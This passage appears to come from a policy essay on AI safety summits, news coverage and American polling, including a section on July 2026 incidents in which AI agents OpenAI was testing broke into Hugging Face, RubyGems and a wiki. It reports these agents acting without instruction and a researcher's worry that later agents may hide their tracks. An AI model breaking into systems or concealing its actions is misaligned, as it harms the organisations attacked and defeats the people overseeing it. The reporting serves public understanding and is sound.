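The Paris summit was much larger. France expected more than 90 countries to attend, and President Emmanuel Macron chaired the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* lists the American vice president, JD Vance, a Chinese vice premier, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the guests. Safety shared one of the programme's five workstreams, "trust, safety and security", and the other four covered public goods, the labour market, culture and global governance.

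Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and several commentators focused on this change of subject. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described the new emphasis as a significant change in AI policymaking. Ross (2025) called the final statement generic in *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit*. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

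A keyword search for "AI safety" would count a report on Vance's speech as coverage of AI risk, even if readers learned from it only that the US government had lost interest in the subject.

The New Delhi summit was larger still. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports hundreds of thousands of participants, compared with just over a hundred at Bletchley. They included representatives of more than 100 countries, among them the leaders of Brazil, France and Spain, as well as the heads of Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to one participant, hardly anyone came from China because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

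The New Delhi Declaration appeared on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. It had been signed by 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The declaration's seven themes, called pillars in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), include secure and trusted systems, access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. It contains no concrete commitments, so it cannot have set the risk thresholds that governments promised in Seoul.

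India's state broadcaster and the American magazine Fortune also described the summit differently, though neither focused mainly on danger. The broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) emphasised that all humanity should share the benefits of AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week of large investments and few binding commitments.

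### How much coverage the summits brought

Nobody appears to have measured newspaper coverage of each AI summit the way Lochner and colleagues measured coverage of climate conferences. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns Bletchley.

Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, collected 24,827 English-language articles published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and 18 November 2023. They used software to group articles with similar wording, labelled the groups by hand, and charted each topic by week. Articles on corporate technology peaked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, shortly after Google announced Bard and Microsoft relaunched Bing. Articles on regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May, just after the White House met the heads of large technology companies. The collection covers more than two weeks after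 the Bletchley summit, but the researchers mention no peak around that time.

This is only weak evidence that Bletchley drew little coverage. The search terms were "large language model", "ChatGPT" and the names of other models, so the search would have missed an article on the summit that used only "frontier AI" or "AI". The researchers also give the peaks as examples, not as a complete list. The May peak doesn't support the shock view, because the White House had planned the meeting.

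Regulation and security made up 31 percent of the British articles, but that share is weak evidence that the summit had an effect. The share in Canada, which hosted no summit, was 35 percent. The British figure also covers nearly six years, most of them before Sunak announced the summit.

Couaran and colleagues' index of risk framing gives a more favourable picture of Bletchley. It peaked in October 2023, just before the summit, though President Biden's executive order may have contributed. The index runs to June 2026, so it must have been lower in the months of the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits. That fits the idea that a summit's subject matters more than its size, but novelty could also explain it, since Bletchley was the first. The index also measures only how much news about AI governance emphasises risk, so a much larger number of articles during the New Delhi summit in February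 2026 could have made up for a lower emphasis.

If coverage of the Paris summit had been split evenly among its five workstreams, about one article in five would have been about trust, safety and security. Paris would then have needed roughly five times as many articles as a summit devoted entirely to safety to bring as much attention to risk.

### A series without a treaty

Countries signed a climate convention first, and it set up the secretariat that now organises the annual climate conference. Velasco and colleagues point out that the AI summits began the opposite way, as meetings with no organisation behind them. No treaty obliges a government to hold the next one, and each host has chosen the subject and guests according to its own national priorities.

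The dates have been just as irregular. When Martin wrote about Bletchley, he expected both the Korean and French summits in 2024, but the French one slipped to February 2025. Each interval so far has been longer than the last, growing from 29 weeks to 70. The Geneva summit has moved to June, after two February summits in a row that might have led editors to expect one at that time of year.

Velasco and colleagues nevertheless consider the "regular cadence" essential to what the first two summits achieved. One of the main contributors, Henry de Zoete, has a stake in this view because he led the British government's work on Bletchley. They also wrote before Paris, when there had been only two summits, too few to show a regular cadence. Their best evidence is about deadlines. In Seoul, the companies promised to have their plans ready for Paris, and Velasco and colleagues argue that such dates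 gave safety teams more influence inside their companies. Martin similarly observes that bureaucracies, in which he includes large technology firms, need deadlines to get things done. Deadlines could have this effect even if the public paid no attention, because they require only a known date and an audience of officials.

The memo proposes a more regular series of summits. Governments would meet once a year, with a smaller technical meeting in between, and choose each host two years ahead. Three successive hosts would plan together, and part of every summit would deal with the governance of advanced AI, whatever else the host wanted to discuss. Governments have at least begun to name hosts further in advance, with Geneva and the United Arab Emirates already chosen. Neither the New Delhi agenda nor the plans for Geneva suggests that they have set aside a similar part of the summit for risk.

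Geneva may also have trouble attracting reporters. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the Swiss government has budgeted about 6 million francs and will leave out the meeting of heads of state and government to save money. Schmidt and colleagues name prominent politicians as one reason for the peaks in climate coverage. However, NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* says the summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual showcase of AI projects that the ITU has held since 2017. Some journalists will therefore be in Geneva anyway, though perhaps to cover the showcase rather than the summit.

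The AI summits also compete with other meetings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the G7 summit of June 2026 at Évian, where the leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies and discussed regulation and infrastructure. A month earlier, their ministers had updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's programme on AI governance, but the leaders' final texts did not mention it. The texts did address a danger that recent deaths have made familiar, calling for a safer digital space for minors, including chatbots that adapt to the user's age.

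### The UN's Global Dialogue

The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a firmer legal basis than the AI summits. UN members agreed to hold it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the first took place in Geneva in July 2026. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti said there that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He also announced the dates of the 2027 summit that week in Geneva.

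A UN meeting doesn't need a president or prime minister who wants to host it. It also lets governments that were not invited to Bletchley take part. But Velasco and colleagues warn that a forum open to every country tends to have a broad agenda and weak results, which are unlikely to make front-page news.

The first Dialogue also took place in the same week as AI for Good. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) ran under a headline about the showcase attracting more visitors than ever. Another version of the title mentioned the debate among governments, but only in its second half. One article cannot show how the press as a whole covered the Dialogue, but this one illustrates how an exhibition can draw attention away from a discussion of rules.

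### Why the hosts broadened the agenda

The hosts had good reasons for moving beyond safety, some of which go back to Bletchley. On the first day of that summit, Kamala Harris, then American vice president, gave a speech in London about people AI was already harming. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Most of the civil society groups in London for the summit were not invited to it and met at the British Library instead. CSIS reports that many of them thought powerful companies had captured the subject of AI safety. Margetts, who studies the use of AI in government, wrote that the focus on existential risk had lowered her expectations of the summit, but she came away thinking it had been important.

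Martin also fears that too much talk of extinction could divert effort, as happened in cybersecurity. Governments prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and neglected the ordinary software flaws that allowed large-scale theft and disruption.

Later hosts also wanted more countries to take part. France emphasised access to AI and wider sharing of its benefits. India, the first host in the global South, made shared benefits the guiding principle of its declaration, and Fortune reports that many participants hoped to stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the gains. Governments with no leading AI company have little say over how developers test frontier models, but they care whether their citizens can use the models. Velasco and colleagues add that leaders put more effort into a summit if they can shape it around their own priorities.

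Switzerland's motto for the 2027 AI summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Its two priorities are prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, though some in Switzerland want a different agenda. Rösti argues that responsible innovation and technological progress support each other. The stated priorities give risk a larger place than it had at the New Delhi summit.

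Ross thinks commentators should not blame the French hosts alone, because the forces behind the change had been at work almost since Bletchley ended. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* also attributes the shift to commercial and political pressures, including competition between countries. If this is right, a fixed agenda would have kept safety on the programme but could not have made Vance want to discuss it.

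Critics object that the summits gave up the subject that had set them apart, the risks of very capable AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accuses the Paris summit of "boosterism" at a time when those risks remained unresolved. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that effects on society were never central at any summit from Bletchley to New Delhi, and now seem to have disappeared from the agenda. The broader programmes that followed Bletchley therefore did not necessarily help the people who had wanted it to spend more time on bias and inequality.

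The critics have the better argument about what the summits should cover, because a summit can invite more countries without adding topics. Nearly every country attends the climate conferences, which are still about the climate. Poorer countries also have their own interest in AI risk, since a cyberattack or an engineered disease would spread beyond the countries that develop AI. The hosts' reasons justify inviting more countries and spending some time on access and benefits, but they don't justify making safety one of five or seven themes.

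RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests setting up a new forum if the existing summits cannot return to managing risk. The model for this forum is the nuclear conferences of the 1950s, especially the 1955 Geneva conference, where experts shared technical knowledge about the safe civilian use of nuclear power. These conferences helped draw attention to nuclear safety. Such a forum would not need prime ministers to attend, but it might get less news coverage than a summit.

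### What lasted between the summits

The strongest argument for the summit series is that it produced institutions and commitments that continue between summits: government institutes that test AI models, promises from companies, and a recurring report by scientists. Downs would have expected these to keep attention above its earlier level.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley. By early 2025, a network linked the European AI Office with the safety institutes or equivalent bodies of nine countries, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of safety testing, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and later that year the US government replaced its own with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Position* treats these changes as part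 of a wider move away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release, though it says each had its own cause.

An institute's name is weak evidence of what its staff do. The British institute still promotes a report on trends in frontier AI next to its *First AI Safety Summit* page, so it has kept at least part of its original subject. The American centre has moved further from the language of the Bletchley summit, because its new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", while the word "security" in the British name still refers to danger.

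The AI institutes could matter most for public attention when something goes wrong. They can prepare proposals in quiet months, as seismologists did between earthquakes, and explain an accident to reporters when one occurs. This effect is indirect, and statistics would record it as attention to the accident rather than to the institute or the summit that led to the institute's creation.

The company commitments had a clear date, which helps journalists as well as safety teams. Sixteen companies had until 10 February 2025 to publish their plans, and campaigners released a tracker after the deadline to check on them. But the deadline fell on the opening day of the Paris summit, when reporters were also covering presidents and a vice president. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had adopted such plans before Seoul, so for them the commitments mostly confirmed what they already did. The commitments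 probably changed more at the other companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the commitments. However, the commitments are voluntary, and neither Paris nor New Delhi gave the companies a comparable new deadline.

The expert report has best kept its original purpose. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it, Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an interim version came out at Seoul. More than 90 experts worked on the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which appeared in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026. Both came out shortly before a summit or in the same month, and both kept "safety" in the title while the summits moved on to action and impact. In the foreword to the first edition, the British and French governments wrote that there would be no adoption of AI without safety, and presented the report as a foundation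 for the discussions in Paris, where safety was a minor theme.

This suggests that an expert report can stay on the same subject more easily than a summit can, because scientists write it and no new host takes over each time. It could still lose its place as the main source, since the United Nations is likely to take over some of the work of summarising the science under the Global Digital Compact.

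It is much less clear whether the report attracts attention of its own. The evidence from climate change is mixed, since IPCC reports led to more coverage in Germany but had no detectable effect in Australia or India.

The timing of the AI report also makes its effect hard to measure. The first edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the second in the same month as the New Delhi summit, so ordinary monthly counts would combine attention to the report with attention to the summit. The two could be easier to separate in 2027. If a third edition follows the same schedule, it will appear early in the year, several months before the Geneva summit, and reporters will have to decide whether it is newsworthy on its own.

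## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what followed

Until the summer of 2026, there had been summits and warnings about AI but no accident of the kind Birkland studied. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is an AI model that works through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. At first neither company knew what had happened. Other laboratories soon disclosed their own incidents.

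If shocks drive attention to AI risk, these incidents should have had a visible effect. Most of the evidence comes from American opinion polls, which measure concern and salience better than they measure attention.

### What the public learned, and when

The disclosures came out over about two months. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* gives their order. The exact dates in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report and from reports by Anadolu Agency, Fortune and Reuters.

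| Date in 2026 | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Somebody had attacked Hugging Face |
| Late July | The attackers were OpenAI's own agents |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April |
| 26 August | The July attack involved a group of about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which took part |
| About 9 September | Anthropic had found a fourth incident |
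| By mid-September | Meta had found one, and OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of code that programmers share |

OpenAI worked out on 20 July, before the public knew, that its agents were probably responsible. But the companies did not fully control when the news came out. Reuters first reported the attack on the wiki, and outside researchers uncovered the one on RubyGems. Security researchers say OpenAI's agents have hit more than two dozen other sites, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

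The staggered disclosures may have prolonged attention. The fullest account of the Hugging Face attack, a 91-page report by independent researchers, appeared six weeks after the attack ended, whereas the worst pictures of an oil spill usually appear within days. The report made the attack look much more serious. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She also doubted that the next warning would be as clear, because later agents might hide their tracks better.

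Research on news coverage may explain why an incident might get more attention in September than in July. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes work by the political scientist Amber Boydstun and colleagues on media storms, sudden bursts of coverage that last at least a week and reach even people who ignore the news. They compared pairs of similar events in which only one set off a storm, and found that a storm needed a dramatic event, a political setting in which the story resonated (similar stories in recent news help), and enough room on the news agenda. The first break-in was dramatic but had few similar stories before it, while by September every new incident followed a series of others.

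The little evidence about the early reaction fits this account. In *Sind Sie bereit für das „durchgedrehte KI“-Täuschungsmanöver?*, a commentary from early August, Knightly reports that Sam Altman said on a podcast that he was a little surprised people had not felt the news more strongly. Knightly wants to show that the story was propaganda, so this is weak evidence. But in a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and the question was about the companies' calls rather than the break-ins.

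### The Global Dialogue and the break-in

July 2026 also included a scheduled event, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days before the break-in began. The public first heard of the break-in on 16 July, so it cannot have drawn news coverage away from the Dialogue's opening week.

Pollsters and reporters rarely mentioned the Dialogue afterwards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Reuters explained its September results by citing the Hugging Face attack, the resignation of a researcher and the calls for a slowdown. Pollsters and reporters choose background they expect readers to recognise, so their choices are a rough sign of what the public had heard about.

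Nobody appears to have published a count of articles for the two events, so the size of the gap is unknown. Such a count would have to account for the technology press mentioning Hugging Face every week regardless of the break-in. The break-in probably also had a better attention ratio than the OpenAI board crisis, because reporters could hardly describe it without saying that AI agents had done something harmful that nobody had told them to do.

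The comparison puts scheduled events at a disadvantage, though, because the Dialogue was a first meeting with a broad agenda, held in the same week as a popular technology fair. A summit of national leaders devoted to AI safety would have been a fairer choice.

### How many Americans fear extinction

Several pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether AI might destroy humanity, and their results range from 17 to 73 percent. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll that the magazine The Argument ran before the incidents. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers one by Politico and the research firm Public First, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

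| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Same | Same | Same | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| Same | Same | Same | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% |
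| Same | Same | Same | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

The gap between The Argument's 27 percent in June and Quinnipiac's 73 percent in September is poor evidence that fear soared over the summer, because a person who thinks extinction unlikely can still be somewhat concerned about it. Within the Politico poll alone, the share ranges from 17 to 63 percent depending on which answers count. The most similar answers are "likely" in June, at 27 percent, and "high risk" in October, at 33 percent. Even that difference could come from the wording, or from surveying voters in one poll and all adults in the other.

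Most people considered other dangers more likely. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Hacking may have come first because the agents had just done it, but ABC gives no earlier figure for comparison.

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, found that people had both worries. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though most wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

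In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent thought its pace was "about right" and 8 percent thought it was "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly the same share said so about protecting workers.

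### Whether concern rose

Only identical questions, asked before and after the public learned of the incidents, can show whether concern rose. There are few of these.

Quinnipiac's polls offer the best before-and-after comparison. In mid-March, 55 percent of 1,397 adults said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that this was a rise of 11 points since April 2025, from about 44 percent. In late September, after the incidents, the share was 53 percent. If the September poll had the same margin of error as the March one (3.3 points), a true rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. Concern on this question therefore grew a great deal in the year before the incidents but apparently did not grow further after them.

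Reuters and Ipsos have asked people since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The share who said it was rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest so far. With about 1,300 people in each poll, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points.

The main exception is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports on an Economist poll of 18 to 21 September. This does not necessarily contradict Quinnipiac, since people can come to see the risks of AI as more serious without expecting more harm in their own daily lives. How much of this rise in concern is due to the incidents depends on whether YouGov's comparison starts before or after July.

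Other polls that asked the same question in different years also show that much of the rise in concern came before the break-in. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, 7 points more than two years before. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Pew conducted the 2026 survey from 22 to 28 June, about two weeks before the break-in. Most of the rise among people aged 30 and older had come by 2023, while concern among younger adults kept climbing.

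Polls published during the disclosures may reflect earlier opinion. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covers a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The article came out on 29 July, in the middle of the disclosures, but large surveys usually take weeks to process, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before the news broke.

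Differently worded questions about slowing AI down could easily suggest the opposite trend. In August 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In September 2026, 55 percent of adults told Reuters and Ipsos that a slowdown would be a good thing. Support did not necessarily fall by 17 points, because the second poll recorded many people as unsure. In Quinnipiac's poll the same month, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and another 30 percent wanted them to stop until the safety of AI systems could be evaluated.

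Concern was already high before July and, on the few questions that allow a comparison, rose little or not at all afterwards. Some people may have moved from "somewhat" to "very" concerned, which would not change the total. Quinnipiac's finding that 38 percent were very concerned about human survival would be a useful starting point for measuring such shifts, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

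### AI's place among election issues

A shock could also move an issue people already worry about up their list of priorities. In The Argument's June poll, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and most voters who thought extinction was likely left it out. Discussing the poll about a month before the break-in, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a higher priority.

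AI was already becoming a more important issue to the public by then. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Yet only 6 percent of the senior congressional staff surveyed in April for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three main issues in the midterm elections of 3 November.

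In the month before the vote, pollsters found that the cost of living mattered most. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), shows how concern about economic problems changed. Pew's July survey ended on the 12th, four days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The latest survey polled 5,062 adults from 28 September to 4 October.

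| Share very concerned about | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol and energy prices | 43% | 60% | 74% |
| Food and consumer prices | 66% | 66% | 73% |
| People unable to find jobs | 45% | 44% | 48% |
| The role of AI in the economy | – | – | 50% |

A shock that everybody feels can sharply raise public concern. The war with Iran pushed up the price of petrol, and the share of people who were very concerned about energy prices rose by 31 points in nine months. Half the public is very concerned about AI in the economy. That is a large share for a technology that barely figured in elections before, but it is still 23 points below the share who are very concerned about the price of food.

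AI was not among the leading issues reported from two October polls of voters. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, reports a Center Square survey of 2,527 voters from 5 to 7 October, who each chose three issues from a list of 21. Inflation came first at 46 percent, up from 41 percent in August, followed by the economy and jobs, healthcare, and government corruption. Government corruption was chosen by 25 percent, so at most a quarter of voters could have chosen AI. Gallup asked 1,057 voters between 1 and 19 October how important various issues were to their vote. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that 50 percent called the economy extremely important, 50 percent said the same of healthcare, and 47 percent said so of the war.

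Gallup's records also show that a shock can change public priorities. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans named terrorism as their top concern in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, compared with less than 1 percent in August 2026. The AI agent incidents killed nobody, so a similar rise in concern about AI would have been very surprising. The later fall in concern about terrorism shows that even a very large shock may not keep an issue at the top for good, although the institutions created after 2001 still exist.

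It is therefore uncertain whether AI's salience rose after July. A doubling from 6 percent to 12 percent, for example, would still leave AI far below inflation. Repeating The Argument's June question would settle this better than any of the October rankings.

It is also unclear whether attention had begun to fall by the election. The last of these polls closed on 19 October, about two weeks before the vote, and none repeats a question about how closely people were following AI news. Later incidents did reach the national press, but The Nation's article gives far more space to the August report on Hugging Face than to the attacks on the wiki and RubyGems. Reporters may have been losing interest in new break-ins, or the Hugging Face attack may have received more coverage because it was the biggest, with the best evidence and the most agents.

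### Other possible causes

Several other developments between late July and October could each have raised attention to AI or changed what people told pollsters. A researcher resigned, executives called for a slowdown, communities fought data centres, workers worried about their jobs, and candidates campaigned for Congress.

The effects of the resignation and the slowdown calls are the hardest to separate from those of the break-ins because of their timing. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in the second week of September. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of slowing down. Politico's interviewers started the next day, and the CBS, Reuters and Economist polls followed within nine days. A respondent in any of these polls could have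 been thinking of the break-ins, the warnings or both. The August Reuters/Ipsos poll came after the first disclosures but before the September warnings, so the 3-point rise between August and September is the closest thing to a measure of what the warnings added, though it may be due to chance.

The incidents may have partly caused the warnings, just as ChatGPT partly caused the launch of Bard. According to The Blaze, warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted Amodei's essay. It is less clear that the break-ins prompted the employees' warnings. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself, a complaint critics had made for years. But Leike's similar post in 2024 reached far fewer people, and the break-ins are an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

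People had also come to distrust the AI executives giving the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An executive's call for restraint may therefore raise less concern than a break-in that outsiders have confirmed.

Opposition to data centres is easier to separate, because it was strong long before July. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent of adults opposed one in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 72 percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use, neither of which involves AI escaping control. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as distinct forms of hostility to AI. Local campaigns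 can nevertheless keep AI in the news and make people more willing to believe negative reports about it. An AP poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* suggests that environmental concern was growing, with about two thirds of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

Fear of job losses follows the same pattern. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points, to 70 percent, in the year to March 2026. Pew found an increase from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026 when it asked about the next two decades. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May most people expected AI to cut jobs, as they had over the past year. These fears explain the growth in concern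 before July better than they explain what happened afterward.

The midterm elections, a scheduled event, gave politicians a reason to talk about AI whether or not anything went wrong. In March, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) predicted that AI would become an important issue in the midterms, because voters wanted regulation and President Trump had sided with the industry. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported that political committees with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 races. It also described a poll, commissioned by a group that campaigns for AI regulation, in which around 85 percent of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio were concerned about such spending.

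The incidents best explain why Americans were reading about AI agents in particular, which none of these rivals explains. They also best explain much of the attention in late July and August, before the resignations and the executives' essays. They don't explain the general dislike of AI well, because most of it predates them.

### Narrative numbing

People may not have responded strongly because they had already heard too many alarming stories. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 study, makes this argument about disasters in general. During COVID-19, the public faced a flood of information, much of it false, and divided along party lines over what to believe. The study contends that these conditions weakened focusing events, so that campaigners' stories about a disaster now persuade fewer people that it matters.

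The evidence comes from a study of 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. It used Google Trends to measure public interest in them over a year. Interest was significantly lower both during and after the pandemic than before it.

Searches may have been lower during the pandemic because COVID-19 left less room in the news, so the result for the years afterwards is more interesting. Even that result rests on only six storms, which is a small sample because hurricanes differ greatly in strength and damage, and people search more for strong ones. Harvey and Maria, both in 2017, drew exceptional attention, so a group containing either would have a high average for reasons unrelated to numbing. The study also measures searches, which show interest in a storm but not whether people accepted an explanation of its causes.

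If numbing applied to the AI incidents, Americans should have split by party over whether the danger was real, and to some extent they did. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Trump called the warnings a hoax. *The “Rogue AI” Scare* (Kyrylenko, 2026), written for the right-wing New American, raised the possibility of a "globalist push".

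Suspicion of the story also came from outside the right. *AI doomsaying*, an opinion piece in India's Mint, argues that frightening stories benefit AI companies by advertising how powerful their products are, shortly before the companies sell shares to the public. This would explain why a company might exaggerate an incident it had already disclosed, but it fits less well with the attacks that outside researchers uncovered and OpenAI played down.

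The parties were also only partly divided over AI risk, and less so than they had been over COVID-19. In the Politico poll, 17 percent of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 61 percent of Trump's voters and 72 percent of his opponent's saw at least a moderate risk. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, both called for federal action.

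Numbing should also make each incident draw less notice than the one before. The limited evidence points the other way, at least up to mid-September, when Coxon's post passed 100 million views after two months of bad news. The flat answers to Quinnipiac's question fit numbing better, but they would look the same if most people who were open to worrying about AI had already begun to worry by March. Another incident as large as the Hugging Face attack would help to tell these explanations apart, because it should draw less attention if people have grown numb, but not if they were simply already worried.

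## The case that schedules and shocks need each other

The AI summits in Paris and New Delhi took place as planned and did little about the risks of AI. The break-ins of July 2026 were alarming, but most repeated poll questions show little or no rise in concern afterwards. A third view is that both results should be expected, because a shock gives officials a reason to act soon, while a schedule gives them a place to act and a deadline for producing something. A summit without a recent shock tends to follow its host's preferences, and alarm tends to fade before anyone has drafted a text if there is no deadline.

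A simple equation shows how this differs from the other two views:

*R* = *a* + *bS* + *cD* + *d*(*S* × *D*)

*R* is the size of the political response. *S* is 1 if a shock has happened recently and 0 otherwise, and *D* is 1 if a relevant date is approaching and 0 otherwise. If shocks drive the response, *b* is large, and if scheduled dates drive it, *c* is large. On the third view, *b* and *c* are small and *d* is large, so a shock and a date together produce a much larger response than the sum of their separate effects. Nobody appears to have estimated these numbers for AI. Testing the third view requires evidence from cases with only a shock or only a date, as well as from cases with both.

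### Predictable and unpredictable windows

Kingdon distinguished policy windows that open on schedule, for example when a law comes up for renewal, from those that open without warning, after a plane crash or an election upset that replaces the people in charge. He allowed for chance, but he thought that "regular cycles of various kinds open and close windows on a schedule".

The Canadian political scientist Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, found four types of window in Kingdon's work:

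- Routine windows open on dates in the political calendar, such as a budget.
- Discretionary windows open when a politician decides to take up a matter that already worries the public.
- Spillover windows open when one issue brings a related issue with it.
- Random windows open because of an accident or crisis.

Howlett expected the types that depend most on fixed procedures to be the most common.

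Later researchers separated getting onto the agenda from getting a decision. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a model by Herweg and colleagues in which a proposal emerges during an "agenda window" and politicians decide whether to adopt it during a later "decision window". The third view fits this model well, since an accident can draw attention to a problem before a vote or a summit forces politicians to decide.

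Public discussion of AI doesn't always lead to more attention from policymakers. Signé cites research on the US Congress by Schiff (2024), who found that social media discussion of AI had this effect when it was about economics, but not when it was about ethics.

### Howlett's test on Canadian debates

Howlett counted how often six issues came up in the Canadian House of Commons and its committees in each of 183 30-day periods between 1977 and 1992. The issues formed three related pairs: acid rain and nuclear power, Native affairs and the constitution, and drug abuse and capital punishment. He compared these counts with newspaper coverage, crime and unemployment rates, and the dates of four kinds of political event. These included throne speeches, which set out the government's plans at the start of a parliamentary session, and first ministers' conferences, where the prime minister meets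 the heads of the provinces.

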